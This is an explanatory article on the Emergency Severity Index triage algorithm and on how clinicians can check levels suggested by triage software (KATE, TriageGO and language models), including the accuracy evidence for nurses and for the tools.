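# Clinician verification of AI-suggested Emergency Severity Index triage levels in emergency departments

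## How the Emergency Severity Index assigns a level

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) is a five-level scale, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent), that emergency departments use to decide which patients to treat first. A nurse usually assigns the level within minutes of a patient's arrival, after a short interview, a look at the patient and a set of vital signs. Some departments now also use software that suggests a level from similar information, and the nurse accepts or changes the suggestion. To check it, the nurse has to compare it with the patient's condition and the rules of the index.

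Emergency departments use triage to sort patients because patients often arrive faster than beds and staff become free. US emergency departments received more than 143 million visits in 2018, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the manual for the current version of the index. The association intends the index for nurses experienced in both emergency nursing and triage. Doctors and other advanced clinicians trained in the method may assign a level, but they should not assign a second one after a nurse has assigned one.

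The nurse has little time to assign a level and is often interrupted. *Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors*, a study of nurses in large referral hospitals, recommends two to five minutes for a quick, accurate assessment. The nurses in that study took 1.4 minutes on average, while earlier work it cites reported averages of up to 5.9 minutes. For *Emergency department triage performance timing*, observers in Tuscany followed 120 nurses through 1,114 triages on a five-level scale. The median triage took 2.6 minutes, and the observers counted 400 interruptions. In *How interruptions affect the triage process in the emergency department*, Johnson, Gillespie and Vance (2018) observed 118 interviews, 57% of which were interrupted.

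The effect of each level depends partly on the building's layout. A level 1 patient goes straight to a treatment room, where a team starts work at once. For a level 2 patient, the triage nurse normally alerts the charge nurse, who runs the floor, to get a bed quickly. Patients at the other levels may sit in the waiting room or go to a "fast track" area for minor problems. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Implementation Handbook and DVDs* lists sending patients to fast track as one of the benefits of the index. The Iranian hospital in *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* sends patients at levels 1 and 2 to the acute section, level 3 to an examination section, and levels 4 and 5 to an outpatient section.

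The ESI sets no maximum wait for any level, unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, which attach times to their categories. In a full department, even level 2 patients wait, although the association says they should not.

### Where the index came from

Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, developed the index in 1998. Two university hospitals began using it in 1999 and five more hospitals followed in 2000, and the developers refined it with feedback from all seven. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US federal body, funded some of the early work and published the handbook starting with the second edition in 2005. In October 2019 the Emergency Nurses Association (2019) announced that it had acquired the index. It released the fifth-edition handbook in March 2023 and noted in *Revisions focus on enhanced use of algorithm to avoid misinterpretations*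 (2023) that research had found wide variation in triage accuracy. The association's *List of updates to ESI Handbook* (2025) shows only small corrections since then, none to a clinical limit.

The association's ties to a maker of triage software matter to a buyer. Two months after the acquisition, the association announced a partnership with the company, Mednition, to update the index with the help of machine learning, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *ENA and Mednition partner on ED triage system* (2019). A Mednition employee is also one of the four listed contributors to the fifth-edition handbook.

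Estimates of how many US emergency departments use the ESI differ considerably. The handbook gives 94%, based on work by Worth and colleagues (2019). Davis, the nursing editor of the trade outlet HealthLeaders, estimates that about 80% of hospitals use it. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of over 70% of emergency departments. By any of these estimates, the ESI is the most widely used triage scale in the US, and hospitals in other countries use it too.

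The fifth edition left the algorithm mostly unchanged. The nurse works through four questions in order, called decision points A to D, and stops as soon as an answer determines the level.

### Decision point A: does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now?

If the answer is yes, the nurse assigns level 1 and stops there. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Emergency Severity Index, Version 4* worded the question more bluntly in its diagram, as "patient dying?"

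The interventions that count are treatments that keep someone alive in the next few minutes. Breathing support through a tube, a surgical airway or an emergency pressure mask counts. So do defibrillation, external pacing of the heart, a needle to release trapped air from the chest, blood transfusion, large-volume fluid resuscitation and control of heavy external bleeding. A few emergency drugs also count, including epinephrine for a severe allergic reaction, naloxone for an opioid overdose and dextrose for dangerously low blood sugar.

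Diagnostic tests, however urgent, do not count as the life-saving interventions that qualify a patient for level 1. A patient with signs of a stroke may need a computed tomography (CT) scan very soon, but is level 2 unless there is another threat to life.

The nurse should answer yes for signs such as a blocked airway, an active seizure or unresponsiveness. The handbook's definition of unresponsiveness includes patients who have newly stopped speaking and following commands, and those who react only to a painful stimulus or not at all. An oxygen saturation below 90% also counts if it is not normal for the patient and comes with other signs of failing breathing. The decision should not depend on how the patient arrived or where they will probably end up. Relatives carry very sick infants in through the front door, and a patient whose low blood sugar responds to dextrose may go home the same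 day but was still level 1 on arrival.

### Decision point B: is this a high-risk situation?

At point B, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk, whether the patient is newly confused, lethargic or disoriented, and whether the patient is in severe pain or distress. A yes to any of these makes the patient level 2.

A high-risk patient is one who could easily get worse, or whose symptoms suggest a condition in which time matters to life, limb, sight or an organ. The Emergency Nurses Association gives a long list of examples:

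- chest pain that suggests a heart problem, in a patient who is stable for now
- a possible ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb), also stable
- fever in a patient on chemotherapy or with a transplanted organ
- active suicidal or homicidal intent
- a needle-stick injury in a health worker

A needle-stick injury is level 2 even though the person is well, because drugs to prevent the infections it can transmit work only if started soon. Some level 2 criteria are close to fixed rules. A pregnant or recently pregnant patient with a systolic blood pressure below 90 or above 150 is level 2 even with no other symptom, and so is anyone who has fallen 20 feet or more. Most criteria require more judgment. For example, abdominal pain can be level 2 or level 3, and the nurse has to weigh age, history and vital signs together to decide.

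On confusion the instruction is simple. When nobody can say whether the confusion is new, the nurse should assume that it is.

A nurse should *consider* level 2 for a patient who reports pain of 7 out of 10 or higher, a criterion that the association says is often misinterpreted. A patient with an injured ankle, for example, may report 10 out of 10. The nurse accepts the score, applies ice, raises the leg and gives a painkiller if standing orders allow it. The patient can then wait, provided that nerves and blood supply are intact. Patients with pain from kidney stones, cancer or a sickle cell crisis are level 2 because the source of the pain is a disorder inside the body. Distress can also be psychological, and the examples include acute grief, the aftermath of a sexual assault and combative behavior at the triage desk.

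Bed availability should not affect the answer at point B. In crowded departments, nurses had gradually begun choosing levels to fit the available space, and colleagues sometimes pressed them to downgrade a patient. Version 4's diagram summarized point B as "shouldn't wait?", which is hard to answer without thinking about the waiting room. For the fifth edition, the association removed two questions from point B so that nurses would judge only the patient's condition.

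### Decision point C: how many resources will the patient need?

If a patient is neither level 1 nor level 2, the nurse predicts how many types of test or treatment the patient will need before a clinician can decide to admit, discharge or transfer them. The nurse assigns level 3 for two or more of these resources, level 4 for one and level 5 for none.

| Counts as a resource | Does not count |
|---|---|
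| Laboratory tests on blood or urine | Bedside (point-of-care) tests |
| Electrocardiogram, plain X-rays | History and physical examination |
| CT, magnetic resonance imaging, ultrasound, angiography | Crutches, splints, slings |
| Intravenous fluids for hydration | A capped intravenous line (saline lock) |
| Intravenous, intramuscular or nebulized drugs | Oral drugs, tetanus shots, prescription refills |
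| Specialist consultation | Phone call to the patient's own doctor |
| Simple procedure, such as stitching a cut (one) | Simple wound care |
| Complex procedure, such as one under sedation (two) | |

The nurse counts types of resources, not individual tests. A blood count and a urinalysis count as one resource because both are laboratory work, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. X-rays of the chest and abdomen count as one, but neck X-rays and a head CT scan count as two.

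It is hard to predict which tests a patient will need before any clinician has examined them, and doing so takes familiarity with how similar patients usually fare. Once the tests are known, they are easy to count. A healthy 22-year-old with pain in the lower right abdomen will probably need blood tests, fluids and a scan, so the level is 3. A 42-year-old who has lost an inhaler and feels fine needs an examination and a prescription, so the level is 5.

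According to the association, a patient should need the same general resources in any department, but its own examples include an exception. A healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat is level 4 in a department that takes throat cultures and level 5 in one that treats on examination alone. The difference matters little for this patient, but it shows that the correct level for the same patient can vary between hospitals.

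### Decision point D: do the vital signs call for a second look?

Before assigning level 3, 4 or 5, the nurse compares a full set of vital signs with fixed limits to catch patients who look well but are not. Version 4 called values beyond these limits "danger-zone vital signs", and the fifth edition calls them "high-risk vital signs".

| Age | Heart rate above (beats/min) | Breathing rate above (breaths/min) |
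|---|---|---|
| Under 1 month | 190 | 60 |
| 1–12 months | 180 | 55 |
| 1–3 years | 140 | 40 |
| 3–5 years | 120 | 35 |
| 5–12 years | 120 | 30 |
| 12–18 years | 100 | 20 |
| Over 18 years | 100 | 20 |

At every age an oxygen saturation below 92% is also out of range.

A value in the danger zone requires the nurse to reconsider the patient's level, but does not by itself move the patient to level 2. Under version 4, too, a level 3 patient with such a value "should be considered" for level 2, according to *The Emergency Severity Index* on the physician's blog Tom Wade MD. The fifth edition is slightly less consistent. Its algorithm instructs the nurse to reassess, whereas its chapter on vital signs recommends moving the patient from level 3 to level 2 if the values remain out of range after the reassessment.

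The worked cases in that chapter illustrate when abnormal vital signs move a patient from level 3 to level 2. A 34-year-old with abdominal pain and vomiting has a heart rate of 102, two beats over the limit, with everything else normal. She stays at level 3. A 57-year-old who has coughed for days has a temperature of 38.5°C, a breathing rate of 26 and an oxygen saturation of 90%, and goes up to level 2. A 72-year-old with advanced lung disease and an infected cat bite also goes up to level 2, because the bite could be causing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Her oxygen saturation of 91% is normal for her, and her lung disease could also explain her fast breathing and pulse, but she takes inhaled steroids, which may mute her response to infection.

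Normal values can also mislead, because drugs such as beta blockers, a common group of heart drugs, slow a pulse that would otherwise be fast. The table has no limits for blood pressure or for adult temperature, although the nurse should consider both. The handbook is inconsistent about feverish infants. Under the algorithm, the nurse should consider level 2 for infants aged one to three months with a temperature above 38°C, but according to the vital-signs chapter, any feverish infant under 90 days should be at least level 2.

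Vital signs come last in the lettered sequence, but the nurse often needs them earlier, to answer A or B. The nurse should not wait for them if that would delay care for someone plainly in danger. In a 2016 Iranian study that the association cites, Nejad and colleagues looked at 551 patients whom staff had moved from level 3 to level 2. Nearly 98% had a fast pulse or fast breathing.

### Two scales in one

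The nurse assigns level 1 or 2, the high-acuity levels, to patients in danger, and sorts patients already judged stable into levels 3 to 5 by expected workload. *Combining a Modified Emergency Severity Index Score with Chief Complaints* (Schunk, Balandin and colleagues, 2026) even describes levels 3 to 5 as a resource-prediction framework and not a measure of urgency.

The steps between levels therefore differ in what they measure. Confusing level 4 with level 5 means misjudging whether someone will need, say, one X-ray, while confusing level 2 with level 3 means misjudging whether the patient may deteriorate while waiting. Level 3 is also the most common level, accounting for 61% of the 5.3 million adult visits that Sax and colleagues studied at 21 Californian hospitals. If the nurse misses a high-risk patient at point B, that patient will probably be assigned level 3, since sick people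 usually need two or more resources. The index offers no way to rank that patient above others at the same level.

All four decision points require judgment, but recognizing a high-risk situation at B and predicting resources at C require the most. Sax and colleagues single out these two parts of the algorithm as subjective. Point A is mostly visible at the bedside. At point D, comparing a pulse with a limit is arithmetic, but deciding what to do about the result takes judgment. The association cites a 2022 study by Levis-Elmelech and colleagues in which experienced nurses still tended to choose levels that were not urgent enough, while newer nurses tended to choose levels that were too urgent.

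### One patient through all four points

In a hypothetical case, a woman drives her 82-year-old father to the hospital after he has had a cough and fever for three days. His temperature is 38.6°C, heart rate 112, breathing rate 26 and oxygen saturation 93%.

At point A, the nurse sees that he is awake, answers in full sentences, and has warm skin and a strong pulse. He needs treatment, but nothing in the next few minutes to keep him alive, so he is not level 1.

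At point B, the nurse asks the daughter whether he is his usual self. He is, and he has no severe pain or obvious struggle to breathe. It is harder to judge whether he is high-risk. Fast breathing and a fast pulse both predict deterioration, and older patients may show fewer signs of a serious infection than younger ones. A nurse who already has the vital signs could reasonably stop here and assign level 2. In this example, the nurse is not yet convinced and continues.

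For point C, he will need blood tests, a chest X-ray and probably intravenous antibiotics. That makes three resources, and level 3 requires at least two, so his provisional level is 3.

At point D his heart rate is over 100 and his breathing rate is over 20. His oxygen saturation is just within the limit. Fever alone can raise the heart rate, so the nurse has to decide whether these vital signs indicate something more serious. In a man of this age with a probable chest infection, they may be signs of early sepsis. His case is similar to that of the 57-year-old in the handbook, who was raised to level 2 despite being much younger. The nurse should assign level 2.

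An 82-year-old at level 3 is at higher risk than a 40-year-old at level 3, so age deserves separate consideration. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, examined 418,025 stays at one US academic center. Patients aged 80 and over died in the hospital or were admitted to intensive care within 24 hours about twice as often as patients aged 18 to 64 at the same ESI levels.

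Small changes to the facts would change his path through the algorithm. New confusion would have made him level 2 at point B, without a resource count. If he took a beta blocker, the same infection might produce a pulse of 88, and only his breathing rate would be out of range. With a breathing rate of 18, a pulse of 102 and no other concerns, level 3 would be defensible.

### When the level is wrong

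Undertriage means assigning a level less urgent than the correct one, such as leaving the 82-year-old man at level 3. Overtriage means assigning a level more urgent than the correct one, such as level 2 for the stable ankle injury with a pain score of 10. Both are forms of mistriage, which Sax and colleagues estimated occurred in about a third of the visits they studied.

Undertriage harms patients by delaying their care, because other patients go first. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) measured these delays in 5,929 patients with one of three emergencies. Among patients with an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, clinicians ordered the CT scan after 46 minutes for undertriaged patients and after 37 minutes for correctly triaged patients. For the undertriaged patients, drugs to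 slow the heart also came 18 minutes later, and the stay in the department was 64 minutes longer. When undertriaged patients had bleeding around the brain, clinicians ordered the scan only 2.4 minutes later, which may not matter clinically, but they ordered blood-pressure drugs 33 minutes later.

The third group had a major heart attack, and undertriage made practically no difference for them. All 21 hospitals had a protocol for the triage nurse to obtain an electrocardiogram quickly, and it was ordered within five minutes whatever the patient's level. A department can evidently protect some patients from the effects of a wrong level with a rule that applies at every level. The study is observational and measured the time to orders, not deaths, so it supports only a claim about delay. For aortic dissection, though, mortality is 0.5% to 2% for each hour after symptoms begin when the tear is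 near the heart, according to earlier research that Sax and colleagues cite.

The harm from overtriage is harder to see. The overtriaged patient may even benefit from faster care, but someone else waits longer for a bed, nurse or scanner. Overtriage can also lead to unnecessary tests and treatment. If a nurse chose level 2 whenever in doubt, undertriage would fall, but level 2 would fill with stable patients and the 82-year-old man would have to wait behind them.

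## How software arrives at a suggested level

Triage software produces a suggested Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level in one of three ways. KATE, sold by Mednition, learns from past visits which level a trained person would assign. TriageGO, sold by Beckman Coulter, estimates how likely the patient is to need intensive care, surgery or a hospital bed, and converts the estimate into a number from 1 to 5. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read the nurse's note and apply the written ESI rules. A 3 looks the same on the screen in KATE and TriageGO, but in KATE it is a prediction of the level a trained person would assign, while in TriageGO it is based on the patient's estimated need for hospital care.

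### KATE: learning from levels that people assigned

Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues built KATE, the model described in *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning* (2020), from 147,052 visits to two US emergency departments in 2015 and 2016. Mednition paid for the work, and all but one of the authors were its employees or contractors.

KATE first splits the typed text into sentences and words, picks out the noun phrases and looks them up in a large medical dictionary that has a code for each clinical term. "Chest pain", "denies chest pain" and "history of myocardial infarction" (a past heart attack) become three separate facts. Two reviewers checked the terms from 800 records and found more than 98% of the terms accurate. KATE sorts phrases about time into broad bins, so "3 days" and "a few days" both become "days".

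The program then adds age, sex, vital signs, pain score, manner of arrival, medical history and medications. The developers also built parts of the ESI into the data, so that KATE, for example, counts the vital signs in the danger zone and flags presentations that the ESI handbook lists as high-risk. For the 82-year-old man with a cough and fever, the data would include both symptoms, the word "days", his age and two vital signs out of range.

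Boosted decision trees turn these facts into a level. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether the breathing rate is above 24. A single tree is crude, so the method trains more trees, each time giving extra weight to the patients that earlier trees got wrong, and combines their results.

The trees need examples with correct levels to learn from, and nurses' levels are often wrong. An emergency nurse and two emergency physicians therefore reviewed 19,652 visits, about 13% of the total, and changed the level in 59% of them. They reviewed only records on which an early version of KATE had assigned a different level from the nurse, so 59% is not the nurses' general error rate. The corrections helped most at level 2, where they improved KATE's accuracy by 17%. If nurses made a mistake so regularly that the early version copied it, the two levels matched and nobody reviewed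 the record. Most of the levels in the training data are still the nurses' own.

A level 3 from KATE is a prediction that a trained person applying the ESI to the patient's record would choose level 3. KATE does not work through decision points A to D or explicitly count resources, although the levels in its training data reflect both. A nurse can check its suggestion directly against the ESI criteria, because both are meant to identify the correct ESI level. In the developers' test, KATE matched the reviewers' agreed level in about three-quarters of cases.

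The design has two weaknesses. The developers left out race and socioeconomic status to limit bias, but any bias in the nurses' levels can still enter through other data that correlate with those traits. They also excluded children under one year old. Mednition's president, James Lakes, told the health technology site HIStalk (2025) that the company was still building models for that age group.

### TriageGO: predicting what will happen to the patient

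TriageGO began as a federally funded project at Johns Hopkins, which adopted it in place of the ESI in 2017, according to an article by one of its developers in the physicians' magazine ACEP Now (Hinson, 2023). Because it replaced the ESI, its developers had no reason to make it reproduce ESI levels.

Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how it works. Levin co-founded the company that first sold the tool and now works for Beckman Coulter's parent company. TriageGO takes the patient's age, sex, manner of arrival, main complaint, active medical problems and five vital signs, including systolic blood pressure. It then estimates the probability of three outcomes:

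- critical care, meaning admission to intensive care or death in the hospital
- emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next
- admission to the hospital

The version in *Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients With Respect to Clinical Outcomes* (2017) made these estimates with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the data. Each hospital gets a model trained for its own patients. As a reason for this, Levin said in *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System* (2017) that patients who come by ambulance to Howard County General Hospital are usually quite sick, while some people take an ambulance to Johns Hopkins Hospital to get something to eat.

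Thresholds then turn the probabilities into a level. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery is above a set value, TriageGO recommends level 1 or 2. For everyone else, the choice between levels 3, 4 and 5 depends on the probability of admission. If the 82-year-old man has a 6% risk of critical care, a 5% threshold for level 2 would put him at level 2, but an 8% threshold would put him at level 3. These numbers are invented because the manufacturer keeps the real thresholds secret. Its white paper, *TriageGO System Helps Johns Hopkins ED*, removed them from a diagram "for proprietary reasons".

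The same white paper plots a target share of patients for each level, which suggests that the developers set the thresholds partly to spread patients usefully across the levels. Hinson likewise sees an advantage in tools that can adapt to a department's resources and operational objectives. A department may have good reasons to want this, but under the ESI, nurses are supposed to ignore bed availability when they judge risk, and a threshold chosen to fit a department's capacity lets bed availability influence the suggested level.

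Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of models that predict critical illness or deterioration in adults. Given one patient who had such an outcome and one who did not, the models assigned the higher risk to the first patient about 87% of the time. The reviewers point out that this good ranking does not show that the models are better at the cutoffs where somebody has to act.

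TriageGO suggests level 3, roughly, when a patient's risk of critical care and emergency surgery is below the hospital's cutoff but the chance of admission is too high for level 4. The level does not reflect a count of resources. A triage coordinator at Johns Hopkins says in the white paper that nurses there now think only about the likelihood of admission, not the work a patient will require.

### When the outcome and the urgency differ

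Ivanov and colleagues object that some patients need treatment at once and still have a good outcome, such as those with low blood sugar, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) or opioid overdose. A man who goes home the same day after dextrose for low blood sugar was still ESI level 1 on arrival. Because the treatment worked, the data an outcome model learns from show no death, intensive care, surgery or admission for his visit, just as they would for a sprained wrist.

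The same reasoning applies to other patients. A health worker with a needle-stick injury is ESI level 2 but will almost certainly go home, as will many people in severe pain.

The developers of a competing product made this criticism without measuring how often such patients get a level that isn't urgent enough. The problem is probably smaller than their examples suggest. Some patients with overdoses or allergic reactions do end up in intensive care, so a model can learn that a breathing rate of 6 is dangerous. Unresponsive patients also tend to go straight to a treatment room before anyone consults software. The worrying cases are patients who look mildly ill at the desk, such as one who is awake after receiving naloxone from the ambulance crew but may stop breathing again when the drug wears off.

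The outcome approach also has a real advantage, because it can rank the many patients whom the ESI leaves together at level 3. The ACEP Now article describes a healthy 20-year-old and a 70-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure, both with chest pain and similar vital signs. Its authors say that both would be level 3 under the ESI and would wait with the same priority, although the older patient is at much higher risk. (A nurse could reasonably call the older patient high-risk at point B, but that depends on the nurse.)

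In the 2017 evaluation, the software suggested a more urgent level for 14,326 ESI level 3 patients. Of these, 6.2% needed critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% for ESI level 3, and 45% were admitted to the hospital, compared with 19%. The comparison somewhat favors the software because it used the outcomes the model was trained to predict. Still, a nurse would want to know which level 3 patients have more than three times the usual risk.

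TriageGO and the ESI can give different levels without either being wrong. Levin's example is a young patient with a headache who would be level 3 under the ESI, and would wait hours for a bed, but level 4 under TriageGO. A nurse who overrides the level 4 suggestion because the patient needs two resources is applying the ESI correctly. Whether the override is right depends on which scale the department has told its nurses to use, so a department that uses TriageGO has to specify the scale in writing.

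### Language models that read the note

A language model generates text one piece at a time, choosing a likely continuation of what came before. To get an ESI level, a developer gives the model the nurse's note and asks for one. The developer can include the ESI rules in the request, rely on what the model learned about the index in its original training, or train it further on triage cases.

In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared several of these arrangements on records from a children's hospital. They used models small enough to run on the hospital's own computers, so patient data stayed in the hospital. In the arrangement that worked best, the model condensed the note into a short case summary and then assigned a level to the summary. A pediatric emergency physician compared 50 summaries with the original notes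 and judged 90% of them faithful. Most of the others left something out, and none contained invented clinical facts. An omission can still matter because the model cannot use a fact missing from the summary.

The wording of the input had a large effect on the suggested level. When one model, Qwen2.5-7B, was given the raw notes, it chose a less urgent level than the nurse for 6% of the children and a more urgent one for 53%. When it was given summaries for the same children, the figures were 21% and 31%.

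Aljohani and colleagues then trained this model on 245 practice cases from the ESI handbook and 117,247 hospital visits with the levels that nurses had assigned. The model learns the rules from the practice cases and learns what nurses at that hospital usually do, including their mistakes, from the visits. After such training, a language model's level 3 means much the same as KATE's. Without it, level 3 depends on how the model interprets the note and the rules, which can vary between models. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, two older chatbots assessed the same children. ChatGPT 4o agreed with the physicians on 76% of them and Grok 3 on 47%.

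Aljohani and colleagues warn that commercial language models often give inconsistent answers when the same request is repeated. Irrelevant details can also change the answer. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes an experiment at UT Southwestern Medical Center with pairs of patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. The researchers asked language models whom to treat first, then changed one detail in the record. A single stigmatizing detail moved some of the high-risk patients down the queue.

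### What the software cannot take in

None of these programs examines the patient. They receive a breathing rate but not the signs of labored breathing, such as leaning forward and straining the neck muscles with every breath. They also miss gray skin, sweating and a vacant look unless somebody types these in. The Johns Hopkins triage coordinator said in 2017 that a patient who is "a rock-solid 4" to the computer can look sicker to the nurse.

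Typing an observation helps only if the software reads that part of the record. KATE and language models process free text, so "pale and sweaty" in the note can affect their suggestion. The published lists of TriageGO's inputs include no free-text note, pain score or measure of consciousness. Going by those lists, if the 82-year-old man were newly confused, TriageGO would register it only if the nurse entered it as the main complaint.

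TriageGO calculates its suggestion when the nurse moves on from the data-entry screen, according to Hinson, cited in Brooks, *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*. If a patient's daughter mentions a minute later that he fainted that morning, the suggestion does not reflect it.

The software can search a medical record that the nurse has no time to open. In Worcester Business Journal's *Since becoming first in nation to implement new emergency room AI program*, Ken Shanahan, who directs emergency medicine at UMass Memorial Medical Center, gives the example of a patient who reports a fever but does not mention a weakened immune system. He explains that KATE can find this in the record and alert the nurse. KATE draws on past records for established patients, according to TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*, but a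 first-time visitor has none.

### What the nurse sees, and when

TriageGO shows its suggestion before the nurse chooses a level. The nurse enters the usual information, and within seconds the patient's record displays a recommended level with a short explanation in plain language. The nurse agrees or enters a different level, and can record a reason for disagreeing. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022) describes the same sequence.

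Levin and colleagues write that nurses keep their autonomy, but nurses may have less freedom to disagree with the tool than that suggests. Hinson told Brooks that most hospitals using it let nurses move only one level up or down from the recommendation. If the tool suggested level 4, a nurse under that restriction could not assign level 2 to a patient who was plainly high-risk. A buyer should ask for the limit to be removed, or at least for a quick way to override it.

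KATE works in the opposite order. The nurse assigns a level first, and KATE sends a message only if its own level is different. Lakes described this sequence to HIStalk, and the Worcester Business Journal reports the same from UMass Memorial, so the company is not the only source. The message includes KATE's reason, and the nurse can change the level or keep it. For suspected sepsis, however, KATE sends an alert whatever level the nurse has chosen. Adventist HealthCare, which uses KATE at three hospitals in Maryland, calls it a "second opinion".

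If KATE gives no alert, the nurse can infer that it reached the same level. This is less reassuring than it seems, because KATE was trained mostly on nurses' levels and may repeat their mistakes. The developers also excluded visits with four or more missing vital signs from their data. A department should ask Mednition how KATE handles records with too little information, so that nurses know whether the absence of an alert means the levels match or KATE produced no level.

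### What a listed reason proves

TriageGO bases its explanations on Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the facts used to make it. Suppose the average patient has a 20% chance of admission. For one patient, knowing only the age raises the estimate to 30%, knowing only the breathing rate raises it to 32%, and knowing both raises it to 50%. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 14 points. The breathing rate adds 12 or 20 points, for a share of 16. The two shares add up to the full 30-point rise. With more facts, the method averages over every possible order, and TriageGO puts the largest shares into words.

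A reason such as "fast breathing and age" shows which facts most affected the estimate. It helps the nurse decide which entries to check first, but it does not show that they are correct. Shanahan describes a nurse who accidentally swaps the heart rate and the breathing rate, recording a heart rate of 18. KATE then suggests a more urgent level. The reason given would be the heart rate, and the right response is to correct the swapped entries and look at the level again.

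The reason also does not show that the fact it cites makes the patient sick. Arrival by ambulance can raise the estimate at one hospital because sick people there tend to come by ambulance, but the ride itself is weak evidence of how sick this patient is. TriageGO's reason explains the estimated risk but not the threshold, so patients just above and just below a threshold can have nearly identical reasons and different levels.

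Language models can write a reason in ESI terms, for example that a patient needs two resources and has normal vital signs. This is easier to check than a list of influential facts, because each statement is either true of the patient or not. But the model generates the explanation the same way it generates the level, and the explanation may not reflect how the model arrived at that level. It is best to treat the explanation as a set of claims to check at the bedside.

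Any of these explanations may omit the most important fact. If nobody recorded that the 82-year-old man is newly confused, the explanation cannot include his confusion, and a list of his fever, age and breathing rate will still look complete.

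## How often nurses and software choose the wrong level

Earlier studies cited by Sax and colleagues found that nurses chose the wrong Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level in 12% to 45% of visits. The estimates vary partly because nurses differ in skill and departments differ in their patients, and partly because the studies defined the correct level differently. Accuracy figures for software also depend on how the correct level is defined, so a buyer who reads "76% accurate" needs to know what the vendor compared the software with.

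### What counts as the correct level

Researchers measure accuracy against a reference standard, the rule or panel that defines the correct level. Triage studies mostly use an expert panel, the care the patient received, or the level the original nurse assigned.

An expert panel reads the triage record and agrees on a level. This method comes closest to the ESI as written, because the experts work through its decision points with the information available at triage. But they never see the patient, so if the nurse noticed gray skin and did not write it down, the panel may count a correct level 2 as overtriage.

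Some researchers judge a triage level by the treatments, tests and admissions that followed. A computer can apply such a rule to millions of visits, but the rule uses information that nobody had at triage. Care also depends on the doctor, and emergency physicians can differ twofold in how many resources they use and how often they admit patients, according to research that Sax and colleagues cite. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) decided against using outcomes as their main standard, partly because prompt treatment can keep an urgent patient out of intensive care.

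The easiest standard to obtain is the level already in the record. Scoring software against it measures agreement with the nurse or physician who assigned the level, so repeating that person's mistake counts as correct and fixing it counts as an error.

Suppose a health worker who feels well comes in after a needle-stick injury. Triage software suggests level 2, but a hurried nurse assigns level 4. The patient has a blood test and goes home with tablets.

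| Reference standard | Verdict on the suggested level 2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Correct | The ESI handbook lists needle-stick injuries in health workers as high-risk |
| Care received | Overtriage | The patient used only one resource |
| Original nurse's level | Overtriage by two levels | The nurse assigned level 4 |

The panel has the better answer here, but the care received might be more informative for another patient. For example, a panel could easily have agreed on level 3 for someone whose record didn't look worrying but who needed a breathing tube 20 minutes later.

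### Nurses judged by the care that followed

In the largest study of nurses' accuracy, Sax and colleagues judged triage levels by the care patients received. The study covered 5.3 million adult visits to Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California between 2016 and 2020, when the hospitals used version 4 of the ESI. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses ranked drugs, procedures and other events by how critical they were, and the researchers combined this ranking with a count of resources. A level 3 patient who received a critical treatment, for example, counted as undertriaged, and one who used fewer than two resources counted as overtriaged. Pairs of clinicians who reviewed 200 records without seeing the computer's classifications agreed with them 96% of the time.

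By these rules, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of patients, overtriaging 28.9% and undertriaging 3.3%. Because few patients are critically ill, the overall undertriage rate can be low even if nurses undertriage many of those who are. Nurses assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of patients who received a critical treatment. The rest were assigned a level at which patients may sit in the waiting room. Some patients needed lifesaving treatment or an equally urgent transfer, such as to an operating room, within an hour of arrival. Nurses put 47% of these patients at level 2 and 14% at levels 3 to 5.

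Part of the overtriage comes from how the researchers counted it. The hospitals' records did not reliably capture stitching or specialist consultations, so neither counted as a resource. A patient who needs only stitches for a cut is level 4 under the ESI, but the study's rules classify that level 4 as overtriage. They also classify a level 2 assigned for severe pain as overtriage if the patient needed only one injection.

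The undertriage figure, however, is probably too low. Suppose the 82-year-old man with a cough and fever from the earlier example had blood tests, an X-ray and antibiotics, needed none of the listed critical treatments, and went to an ordinary ward. The study would accept either level 2 or level 3 as correct, because both require only that he used at least two resources and received no treatment critical enough to call for a higher level. It would therefore not count an error if a nurse missed his high-risk condition at decision point B and assigned level 3.

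Judging triage levels in hindsight can also be unfair to nurses, because some patients are stable at triage and get worse later. The researchers used treatment times to account for this, but acknowledge that they could not do so fully.

Sax and colleagues classed about a third of the undertriage as clinically meaningful, or roughly 1 in 90 visits. Much of it involved dangerously low blood sugar. Among level 3 patients who should have been level 2 because of a critical drug, about half had received concentrated dextrose, which treats this condition. More than half of these patients were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, a diabetes drug that can cause low blood sugar. A nurse could catch many of these cases by checking the medication list and measuring blood sugar.

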